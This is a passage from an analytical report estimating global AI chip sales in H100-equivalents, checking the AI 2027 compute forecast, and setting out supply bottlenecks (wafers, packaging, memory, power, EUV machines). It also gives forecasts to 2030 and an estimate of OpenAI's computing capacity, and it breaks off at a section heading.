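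Epoch AI last updated the dataset on 24 November 2026. In its earlier data, sales were about 4.4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and it estimates that quarterly sales are growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the cumulative total would have reached roughly 32 million H100e by the end of June 2026 and 41 million by the end of September. TPUs would then make up about a quarter of new computing power, so Google has gained a little on Nvidia.

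The press report *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher world total of 44 million H100e. Liang writes that the data centers in another Epoch AI dataset had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. But the 12 million appears to include data centers still under construction. If the 27% does not, the true total would be lower, so the estimate of 32 million for mid-year seems safer.

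### Why two growth rates circulate

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Its figure of 2.5 times a year since 2024 dates from October. Both are growth rates of shipments, not of the total stock, although the January headline refers to "total available computing capacity". The January figure comes from a trend line through the computing power sold in each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* explains that the October figure also measures the computing power of chips sold each quarter.

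The figures differ because the trends start on different dates, and only the January trend includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold growth a year, so the figures are consistent.

The January trend may also be slightly too high, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so adding their chips to the count looks like growth. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the total at the time. But in its own table, they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, or a fifth after the later cut to the Trainium2 figures. If they had held the same share in earlier years, the trend would be growth of about 3 times a year.

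For a forecast, 2.5 is the better starting point, since nothing suggests that another year like 2023 is coming. Epoch AI finds some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that it could be a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, by October 2026, but had recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July.

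The spending figures give some reason to think the lull was real. Epoch AI has estimated quarterly spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and how much performance buyers got per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, spending roughly tripled in 2024, to $120 billion, while performance per dollar rose by only 23%. Again, a little of the increase in spending comes from the makers that enter the data in 2024. In 2025 spending grew only 1.6-fold, to $196 billion, but performance per dollar nearly doubled because buyers moved to Blackwell.

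AI chip shipments kept growing on trend in 2025 mainly because the chips got better. Performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, mostly in jumps when new generations arrive. In a year without a new generation, spending alone would have to grow about 2.5 times to keep shipments on trend, and in 2025 it grew far less than that.

### Checking the AI 2027 production forecast

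Dean's figure of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 looks close to Epoch AI's count of about 20 million sold by then, but the two use slightly different units. The units match for most chips, but the B300 is an important exception.

Epoch AI's price data happen to use the same measure as Dean. They show that the B300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000. It costs about $43,000, so:

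2.33 × 43,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 3.9 H100s

The B300 counts as only 2.5 H100e by 8-bit performance, probably because that measure ignores the chip's especially fast 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million B300s in 2025, so using Dean's unit instead of the 8-bit measure adds about 2 million H100e to that year's sales.

Multiplying each quarter's spending by its performance per dollar gives yearly sales in Dean's unit, and counting the B300 as 2.5 gives them in Epoch AI's:

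| Million H100e | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in Dean's forecast | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Sales, 8-bit unit | 1.3 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Sales, Dean's unit | 1.3 | 5.0 | 15.6 |

Only the last column tests a forecast, because Dean was estimating the past for 2023 and 2024. Sales in 2025 were 25% above his figure in the 8-bit unit and about 40% above it in his own unit. The error in his total stock is smaller because he started 2025 too high, with 8.5 million H100e against about 6.6 million in Epoch AI's data. In his unit, total sales by the end of 2025 were about 22 million, against his 18 million.

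Dean also appears to subtract worn-out chips and Epoch AI does not, but sales before 2023 were so small that this can explain very little of the gap. Dean forecast production, while Epoch AI counts sales, which Nvidia and Broadcom record some time after a chip leaves the factory. Because output was rising, production in 2025 was probably even higher than sales.

Dean forecast that 25 million H100e would be produced in 2026 and that the stock would reach 40 million by the end of the year. If sales have kept growing 2.5 times a year, they reached about 21 million in the first nine months and will reach about 32 million for the year. Cumulative sales would have passed 40 million around the end of September, three months early, and would reach about 52 million by the end of the year. These sales figures use 8-bit performance, and they would exceed Dean's forecast by more if converted to his unit.

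Growth could therefore slow a good deal and still match Dean's forecast for 2027. Sales of 48 million that year, only 1.5 times the sales expected for 2026, would raise the stock from 52 million to the forecast 100 million by the end of the year.

### Whether H100e is the right unit

The B300 also shows that the H100e doesn't account for differences in memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 but the same rating. Epoch AI counts the H200 and the H100 as one product, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. When buyers move from one of these chips to its successor, the dataset records no improvement per chip, even though the successor costs more.

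This may account for some of the apparent slowdown in Epoch AI's series. In the last quarter of 2025, when the B300 dominated Nvidia's sales, the computing power sold was 2.3 times the year-earlier figure when measured in the 8-bit unit and 2.8 times when measured in Dean's unit.

Memory matters most when a chip is running a model, because reading from it often takes longer than the arithmetic. Large models also run on many chips at once, which have to exchange data quickly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduces an Inference Performance Index, which combines a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory and its links to other chips.

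Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to calculate the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity. Total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so the average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. These figures cover only one year, which may have been unusual because most of Nvidia's sales had recently moved to racks that link 72 chips together. That change helps agents a lot, and similarly large changes may not happen every year.

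The H100e is still a reasonable unit for training. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate there, because arithmetic usually limits the speed of training. But developers use a large part of their chips for other work. In Dean's division for 2026, 54% of the leading developer's computing power goes to tasks that consist mainly of running models: making synthetic data, running AI researchers, serving customers and monitoring.

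A forecast that uses H100e throughout may therefore underestimate the computing power left over for research. In Dean's forecast, the developer uses 28% of its computing power to serve customers in 2026. If each H100e could do 1.8 times as much of that work, the same service would need about 16%, and the developer could use the difference for experiments or training. But customers would probably use much of the extra capacity, since demand for agents is growing too.

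## What limits chip output, and forecasts to 2030

AI chip sales are exceeding Dean's forecast, but they can keep growing only as fast as parts suppliers can expand. TSMC prints most AI processors on silicon wafers. TSMC or another packaging company then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The buyer needs a data center with enough electricity to run the finished chip. In late 2026, wafers, packaging and memory are all scarce. Memory is probably the scarcest, and its makers expect the shortage to last at least through 2028. By the end of the decade, the supply of machines that print chips on wafers is more likely to be the main limit.

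### Wafers

Dean expected wafers to be plentiful until after 2027, but they became scarce sooner. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said their own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI (Statementdog, *TSMC 2025 Q4 Earnings Call Transcript*, in Chinese). In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between demand and supply was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a Record*, in Chinese).

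Part of the reason is probably that Dean treated TSMC's two most advanced production lines, for its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes, as one pool. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of technology.) The leading AI chips have been moving to the 3-nanometer process, so spare 5-nanometer capacity adds to their supply only if TSMC converts it. AI chips also face new competition for wafers from ordinary processors (CPUs). AI agents have raised demand for CPUs in data centers, and these use the same advanced processes, as Wei explained in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC agrees with its customers how to divide its wafers between CPUs and AI chips.

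TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned size, but it is making an exception for the 3-nanometer process. Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Earnings Call* (in Chinese), gives the schedule from October:

| New 3-nanometer factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
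| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, and it expects its capacity for the newer 2-nanometer process to more than double in 2027. TSMC announced the additional factory in Tainan in October 2026, so a factory for an existing process can apparently start production less than two years after it is announced. A new process takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production. Most of the wafer capacity for 2027 and 2028 therefore depends on decisions that TSMC has already made.

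TSMC raised its capital spending plan for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Zhang reports an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027 in Bloomberg's survey, but Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. These forecasts are 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 plan. Most of the wafers from the 2027 spending would arrive in 2028 or later.

Even if everything goes to plan, TSMC will not build as much as its customers ask for. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said he believed that each customer gave him an honest forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because the customers can't all win as much business as they expect. TSMC builds for its own, lower estimate of demand, so wafers will stay scarce if the customers are right.

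Samsung also makes advanced processors, but it has little spare capacity. It expects demand for its 8-nanometer and newer processes to exceed capacity in 2027, according to *Samsung: Next Year's HBM Sold Out* (Kwon 2026, in Korean). Samsung is still installing equipment at its new factory in Taylor, Texas.

### Advanced packaging

In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering an analyst's question about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology. Wei welcomed it, because customers who can get their chips packaged elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC, and wafers bring in most of TSMC's revenue. TSMC therefore has good reason not to let packaging limit its sales for long.

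Statementdog reports that packaging made up slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and is expected to reach the low teens in 2026. TSMC's total revenue is now expected to grow by 44% in 2026. If packaging's share rose from 11% to 13%, packaging revenue would grow by a factor of 1.44 × 13 ÷ 11, or about 1.7. This is close to the factor of 1.65 that Dean expected, though some of the growth may come from higher prices.

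Dean also expected packaging to get harder, and it has. TSMC's largest packages in volume production have five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages hold more silicon, so a packaging line can make fewer of them and still produce the same total computing power.

Packaging is still easier to expand than wafer production. The industry's packaging capacity reportedly grew 2.5-fold in 2024 alone, and TSMC plans to spend only 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing and masks together, compared with 70–80% on advanced wafer processes. A packaging shortage can delay chips for a year or so, but it is unlikely to be the main limit on chip output all the way to 2030.

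### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. *Demand Is Twice Supply* (Dong, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the company considers all of its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) effectively sold through 2029. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, which cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It is still negotiating contracts for the rest of the memory it considers sold.

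Samsung has sold all of its HBM for 2027. It has long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers and is negotiating with 10 more. It wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030. The large cloud companies are among the main holders of these contracts, so a developer that rents from them benefits from the memory they have reserved. A company that starts designing its own AI chip now would find much less memory left to buy.

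Both manufacturers are expanding, but slowly compared with demand. SK Hynix's M15X factory will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and the first factory at its new site in Yongin will begin adding output in 2027. Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK Hynix: DRAM and HBM Sold Out to 2029* (in Korean), report that the company will build the shells of further factories early but equip them in stages, as demand develops. Equipping them in stages protects the company from building too much, so forecasters cannot count every announced factory as future supply.

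New factories also add less memory than they used to. HBM takes more processing than ordinary memory, and Samsung says the next two generations of HBM will have larger dies with more layers of wiring, so each wafer will yield fewer dies. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, and SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030.

These companies profit from talk of a shortage because it encourages customers to sign long contracts, but SK Hynix's financial results are also evidence of one. Its third-quarter revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). A memory maker with competitors could hardly earn that much unless supply were very short.

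Buyers have also started to accept less memory per chip. An HBM stack for the latest AI chips usually has 12 memory dies, but some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, plan to use stacks of 8. The same number of dies could then supply up to 1.5 times as many AI chips. Newer dies hold more data, which makes up for much of the lost capacity.

This makes memory less of a limit on the number of H100e, but it still limits useful work just as much. Part of the shortage would slow the growth of inference capacity without changing chip counts.

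### Powered data centers

A chip can't be used until its owner has a building and a power supply for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of AI computing in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Juijn and colleagues put the capacity of AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Dean had forecast 15 gigawatts for that date. His estimate of the number of chips was close, so he probably underestimated how much power each chip needs, including cooling and other equipment.

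The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, about as fast as TSMC can add a factory. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. SK Hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. These growth rates are only slightly above or below the growth in new chips' demand for power, so there is little spare power.

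TSMC said in January that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead. On its July call, an analyst asked whether TSMC's chips would end up waiting for data centers. Wei replied that the company was checking its customers' progress on buildings and racks so that its chips would not sit in storage. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centers, and it described the results as good.

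TSMC's checks are decent evidence that electricity is not limiting chip production in 2026. TSMC wants investors to believe that its customers can use everything it makes, but it would also lose money if it built factories for chips that nobody could power. The checks are weaker evidence about deployment, because a site that is on schedule in October can still get its grid connection months late. Such delays would lengthen the deployment lag and shrink the working stock, even if chip sales stayed on trend.

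Power could become a tighter limit later. Dean projects that the United States will have 1,350 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2027 and that AI will need about 3.5% of it. Juijn and colleagues expect 373 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, with slightly less than 70% of it, or about 255 gigawatts, in the United States. That would be nearly a fifth of the capacity Dean projects for 2027.

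### Which shortage holds output back

Suppliers name different bottlenecks. TSMC named wafers in January and packaging in July. SK Hynix and Samsung point to memory, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines for printing advanced chips, says it cannot meet demand either. Each may be right that it cannot fill its own orders, but at any one time only the scarcest part limits how many AI chips the industry can finish.

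By late 2026 the main limit on chip output was probably memory. Customers who cut their memory stacks from 12 layers to 8 are trying to build more AI chips from the same supply of memory. This helps only if they can also get the extra processors and packaging, which suggests that those were less scarce. Earlier in the year packaging may have mattered more, as Wei's remark in July suggests.

Memory will probably remain the limit on chip output in 2027. Samsung has no HBM left to sell for that year, and Kwon and Park report that SK Hynix has also settled its volumes and prices. Wafer supply should improve somewhat as the first Tainan factory and the Arizona factory open and 2-nanometer capacity doubles. The two memory makers still expect a shortage in 2028, but wafers could become just as scarce, because ASML does not expect to make enough machines for everyone who wants to expand.

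None of this has stopped growth so far. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. It has also reserved a great deal of future supply. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, which is more than a year of revenue at the current rate. That total overstates how much Nvidia has on order because it includes commitments to customers.

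### Spending and the buyers who compete for supply

The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year and is approaching $1 trillion a year. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The hyperscalers' total also includes things such as warehouses and ordinary servers, but actual spending seems to be at least keeping up with his forecast.

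It cannot grow at this rate indefinitely. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses bring in, in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding. SK Hynix expects cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. If the hyperscalers did so from a starting point where spending equals cash flow, and cash flow grew by 20%, they would need outside money or savings for a quarter of the total:

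(1.6 − 1.2) ÷ 1.6 = 25%

Large, profitable companies can raise that much for a year or two. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power. Financing looks less certain in the longer term. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, and a few more doublings would make it one of the largest items in the economy.

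Rising prices also make growth in spending a poor measure of growth in computing power while supplies are this short. When memory makers raise prices severalfold, some of the hyperscalers' extra spending buys no additional memory. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

Export rules affect who gets the chips more than how many the industry makes. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter excludes data center computing sales there, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) notes. Since 19 November 2026, the US has also required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.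 This makes it harder for those companies to rent access abroad to chips they cannot buy in China.

While factories run near full capacity, other customers will buy the chips that Chinese companies cannot, so the rules increase the supply for American developers. The gain is probably small, because China's share of the market is already small. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

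### Whether output growth will fall to 1.25 times a year

Dean expected growth in chip output to slow to about 1.25 times a year after 2027, when wafers would become the limit. Further growth would then require new wafer capacity, which depends on ASML's EUV machines.

In July, ASML planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). According to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), the company said three months later that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into expanding further. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

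A factory keeps its EUV machines for many years, so the capacity to print wafers depends on the whole fleet, which grows more slowly than ASML's sales. Juijn and colleagues assume a fleet of around 700 machines by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. Suppose that ASML carries out its plans for 2027 and 2028 and then keeps its output level. Counting back from 700 at the end of 2030 gives:

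| Year | New EUV machines | Fleet at year's end | Growth of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 285 | 1.30× |
| 2027 | 85 | 370 | 1.30× |
| 2028 | 110 | 480 | 1.30× |
| 2029 | 110 | 590 | 1.23× |
| 2030 | 110 | 700 | 1.19× |

This implies a fleet of only 220 machines at the start of 2026. If the world had 300 by then, the same additions would make the fleet grow by 16–24% a year. In both cases, the capacity to print advanced wafers grows at roughly the rate Dean gave for AI chips.

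AI chip output can grow faster than the fleet of machines for a while if chipmakers shift wafers from other products. The part of TSMC's business that includes AI chips and CPUs made up 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones another 21%. If that 68% rose to 90% over three years, the shift would add about 10% a year to AI output. With a fleet that grows 1.3 times a year, AI output would then grow about 1.4 times a year. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of revenue as shares of wafers and counts the CPUs as AI. Output can also grow faster than the fleet because ASML sells upgrades that make existing machines more productive. Once most wafers go to AI chips, growth would slow towards that of the fleet.

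Memory supply suggests a similar growth rate. SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027. HBM output can grow faster if manufacturers shift production from memory for phones and computers, but this gain also ends when there is little left to shift.

TSMC's own guidance for AI accelerators is higher, but it doesn't contradict the slowdown in Dean's figures. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029 (MarketBeat, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Dean's figures for chip output, which include growth of 25% in both 2028 and 2029, average 48% a year over the same period. The two would agree if TSMC's revenue per chip of a given size rose by about 6% a year, which is quite plausible.

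Since then TSMC has become more optimistic. In July Wei declined to give a new growth rate but said it was "stronger than what we said before". He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. Growth of 1.25 times therefore looks too low for 2028, when TSMC's new factories will be adding output, and around 1.4 times seems more likely. By 2030 Dean's figure looks about right, unless ASML expands well beyond its current plans.

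### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

Computing power would still grow fast if chip output grew more slowly, because chips keep improving. With Dean's efficiency gain of 1.35 times a year, output growth of 1.25 times a year would mean 1.7 times growth in H100e, and output growth of 1.4 times would mean 1.9 times.

The best guide to growth in 2027 is Nvidia's expectation that its revenue will rise by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which roughly covers that calendar year. If performance per dollar improves by between 23%, as in 2024, and 49%, the recent average, the computing power Nvidia sells will grow 2.2 to 2.6 times (1.75 × 1.23 to 1.75 × 1.49). The lower figure seems safer while memory costs are rising. If the whole market grows 2.2 times from about 32 million H100e in 2026, sales in 2027 will be about 70 million H100e, and cumulative sales will reach roughly 120 million, more than Dean's 100 million.

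Comparing this with forecasts in gigawatts requires an estimate of how much power each H100e will need. The 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 served about 20 million H100e, or 1.5 kilowatts each. In Dean's figures, power per H100e falls by about a fifth each year. If that continues, it will be about 0.51 kilowatts at the end of 2030 and 0.41 at the end of 2031. The growth rates above then lead to these totals for the end of 2030:

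| Yearly growth in sales after 2027 | Total sold (million H100e) | Power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (chip output grows 1.25×) | 790 | 400 |
| 1.9× (chip output grows 1.4×) | 990 | 510 |
| 2.5× (the trend since 2024) | 1,840 | 940 |

The trend of 2.5 times probably cannot last that long. Juijn and colleagues calculate that if all the world's EUV machines made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 780–870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. Half of the machines, which they consider a conservative limit, could produce enough for 390–430 gigawatts. The slowest growth in the table already comes close to that amount, and growth of 1.9 times would need more than half of the machines.

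The conversion to gigawatts is the weak point in this comparison. At the largest sites, computing power has doubled every seven months and electrical power every ten, so computing per watt has improved by about 1.4 times a year. If the whole stock improved that fast, each total in the table would need about half as much power. But the largest sites use the newest chips, so the average chip will probably improve more slowly.

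Juijn and colleagues' forecast is more cautious than it first appears. Growing from 30 gigawatts to 2.2 times that level would add 36 gigawatts in 2026. In the forecast's last year, capacity grows by a factor of 1.25 to 373 gigawatts, which adds about 75. The capacity added each year therefore only doubles in five years, an average growth of about 16% a year. Dean expected that kind of slowdown to start after 2027, but in this forecast it has to start almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's outlook for 2027 and TSMC's new factories.

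The oldest forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. After allowing for other developers and for serving customers, Epoch estimated that one developer could have 100 million H100e for such a run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. That would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations, but Epoch expected electrical power to limit the run to about 2 × 10²⁹. It identified packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production. Memory has been a main limit, as Epoch expected, but so far chip supply has held the industry back more than power has.

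*AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, covers only the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. It forecasts shipments of more than 15 million in 2028, which would exceed GPU shipments for the first time. This would not relieve the wafer shortage, because TSMC makes about 99% of these chips too.

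Google shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. For custom chip shipments to reach 15 million in 2028, it would have to ship nearly 2 million a quarter that year if it kept the 52% share that Counterpoint expects for 2027. That increase is large but not absurd over two years. The 15 million custom chips would provide about 38 million H100e if each matched the late-2026 TPU average of 2.5 H100e. GPUs would add at most 90 million H100e if each matched six H100s, as Dean expected of Nvidia's Rubin. The sum of nearly 130 million is close to the 120 million that growth of 1.7 times gives for 2028.

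The table below puts the forecasts side by side. The conversions use the power and price figures above and are only approximate:

| Forecast | What it measures | Original figure | Approximate equivalent in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Chips for one training run in 2030 | 100 million H100e (20–400 million) | The same |
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | The same |
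| Dean's spreadsheet, 2025 | World stock, 2030 | 435 GW | 850 million H100e |
| Juijn and colleagues, 2026 | World stock, 2031 | 373 GW | 900 million H100e |
| TSMC, January 2026 | Revenue from AI accelerators, 2024–2029 | Growth in the mid-to-high 50s of percent a year | Up to 210 million H100e made in 2029 |
| Counterpoint Research, January 2026 | Custom chips shipped in 2028 | Over 15 million chips | Over 38 million H100e |
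| SK Hynix, October 2026 | Market for AI data center infrastructure, to 2030 | Growth of 40% a year | Sales grow 1.7–2.1× a year |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Its revenue in fiscal 2028 | Growth of about 75% | Its sales grow 2.2–2.6× |

The TSMC figure starts from the 5 million H100e sold in 2024 and assumes that TSMC's revenue per chip of a given size does not rise. Price increases would lower the figure, so it is an upper estimate of what the January guidance implied, but TSMC has since raised its expectations. Growth of 1.7 times after 2027 would also lead to sales of about 200 million H100e in 2029.

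Most of these forecasts are compatible with a world stock of between 600 million and 1 billion H100e at the end of 2030. That is 30 to 50 times the total sold by the end of 2025, or growth of about 2 to 2.2 times a year, fastest in the first two years. The chipmakers' figures depend on customers being able to keep paying, and none allows for a fall in demand. If the hyperscalers ran short of money in 2028, factories that TSMC and SK Hynix are building now could stand partly idle, and the stock would end up well below this range.

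## OpenAI: from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts

A research forecast needs the world's stock of chips and two other numbers. OpenAI is the best case for estimating those two, because it is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity for several years in a row. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that capacity as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

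Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, points out that revenue grew at the same pace. At the end of each year, OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. She concludes that too little computing power was holding revenue back, and that more computing power would have brought in customers sooner. The figures fit equally well with the opposite explanation, that OpenAI could rent more chips only as its revenue and funding grew.

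### From gigawatts to H100e

A megawatt of new chips does far more work than a megawatt of old ones, so the conversion depends on which chips OpenAI had. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay for installation. It also assumes that older chips stay in use, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of them on long contracts. It then takes the power of a typical server, divides it by the number of chips inside, and adds about 14% for other computing equipment:

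| Chip | Power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 930 | 0.32 | 350 |
| H100, H200 | 1,450 | 1 | 690 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| GB300 | 2,220 | 2.5 | 1,130 |

(The GB200 and GB300 are the B200 and B300 as Nvidia sells them in large racks.)

OpenAI's estimated computing power was about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its electrical power grew 9.5-fold and its computing power grew 17-fold. In 2025 OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts and 1.36 million H100e, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt. That average implies that roughly two thirds of the new electrical power went to Blackwell chips and the rest to the older Hopper generation.

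Rounding contributes little to Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for the end of 2025, since an error of 50 megawatts is under 3% of 1.9 gigawatts. The deployment lag matters more because it affects how many of the new chips were Blackwells. Varying the lag across Epoch AI's range lowers the estimate by up to 17% or raises it by up to 16%. Rounding has a larger effect on growth rates. An error of 50 megawatts is a quarter of the 2023 figure, so the growth rate for 2024 is much less certain than the one for 2025.

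It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figures include cooling and other losses. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. If they do include those losses, the total for 2025 could be just over 1 million H100e.

OpenAI may also have received new chips sooner than Nvidia's average customer. Its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, runs GB200s, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). But even if every chip OpenAI added in 2025 had been a GB200, its total would have been about 1.95 million H100e, only 12% above Epoch AI's estimate.

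### Cloud spending as a cross-check

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these yearly totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at each year's end, and divides by the price of renting a chip. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, a price that reproduces Epoch AI's median, this gives:

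$24.4 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

This is 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods share almost no inputs, so their agreement is good evidence that 1.74 million is roughly right, and it makes it less likely that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 386,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method needs more assumptions. The spending method also has a wider interval for 2025, from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

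As a weaker check, Nvidia's annual report says that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of that, which fits that description but doesn't confirm the number.

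### A usage share of 10–15%

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share was around 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, depending on how many of the world's chips were in use.

The upper figure is probably too high, because it assumes a longer lag for the world's chips but not for OpenAI's. A longer lag lowers both totals. Applying Epoch AI's lag adjustments to both sides gives roughly:

| Deployment lag | OpenAI (million H100e) | Working stock (million H100e) | Usage share |
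|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 2.0 | 18 | 11% |
| One quarter | 1.74 | 16 | 11% |
| Two quarters | 1.45 | 12 | 12% |

If OpenAI's chips take as long to install as everyone else's, the lag hardly affects the share. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the power conversion. Dividing Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI by 16 million gives a share of 8% to 14%. A year earlier, the share was about 8%, assuming a one-quarter lag left about 4.7 million H100e in use.

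### The chips Microsoft runs

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, to sell access to the models and for products such as its Copilot assistant. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought counting these servers might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. By September it treated 25% as a high estimate. An extra 25% would bring OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e, or 14% of the working stock.

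There is now little reason to count these Microsoft servers as OpenAI's. They earned OpenAI money from customers, as many of its own chips do, but before 2026 OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from them. It stopped receiving even that after the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

Counting Microsoft's servers should not change a research forecast, as long as the research fraction is calculated from a total that also includes them. If half of OpenAI's own 1.74 million H100e were used for research, adding Microsoft's servers would lower the research fraction to 40% and leave research compute at 0.87 million H100e. A forecaster who adds the servers but keeps the fraction at 50% would get 1.09 million, which is 25% too high.

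Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude Microsoft's servers, but it is not sure. If the 1.9 gigawatts include them, OpenAI's own fleet could have been as small as 1.4 million H100e. The spending check is mild evidence against this, because OpenAI's cloud bill presumably excludes Microsoft's costs and still implies a fleet of 1.64 million.

### How much went to research

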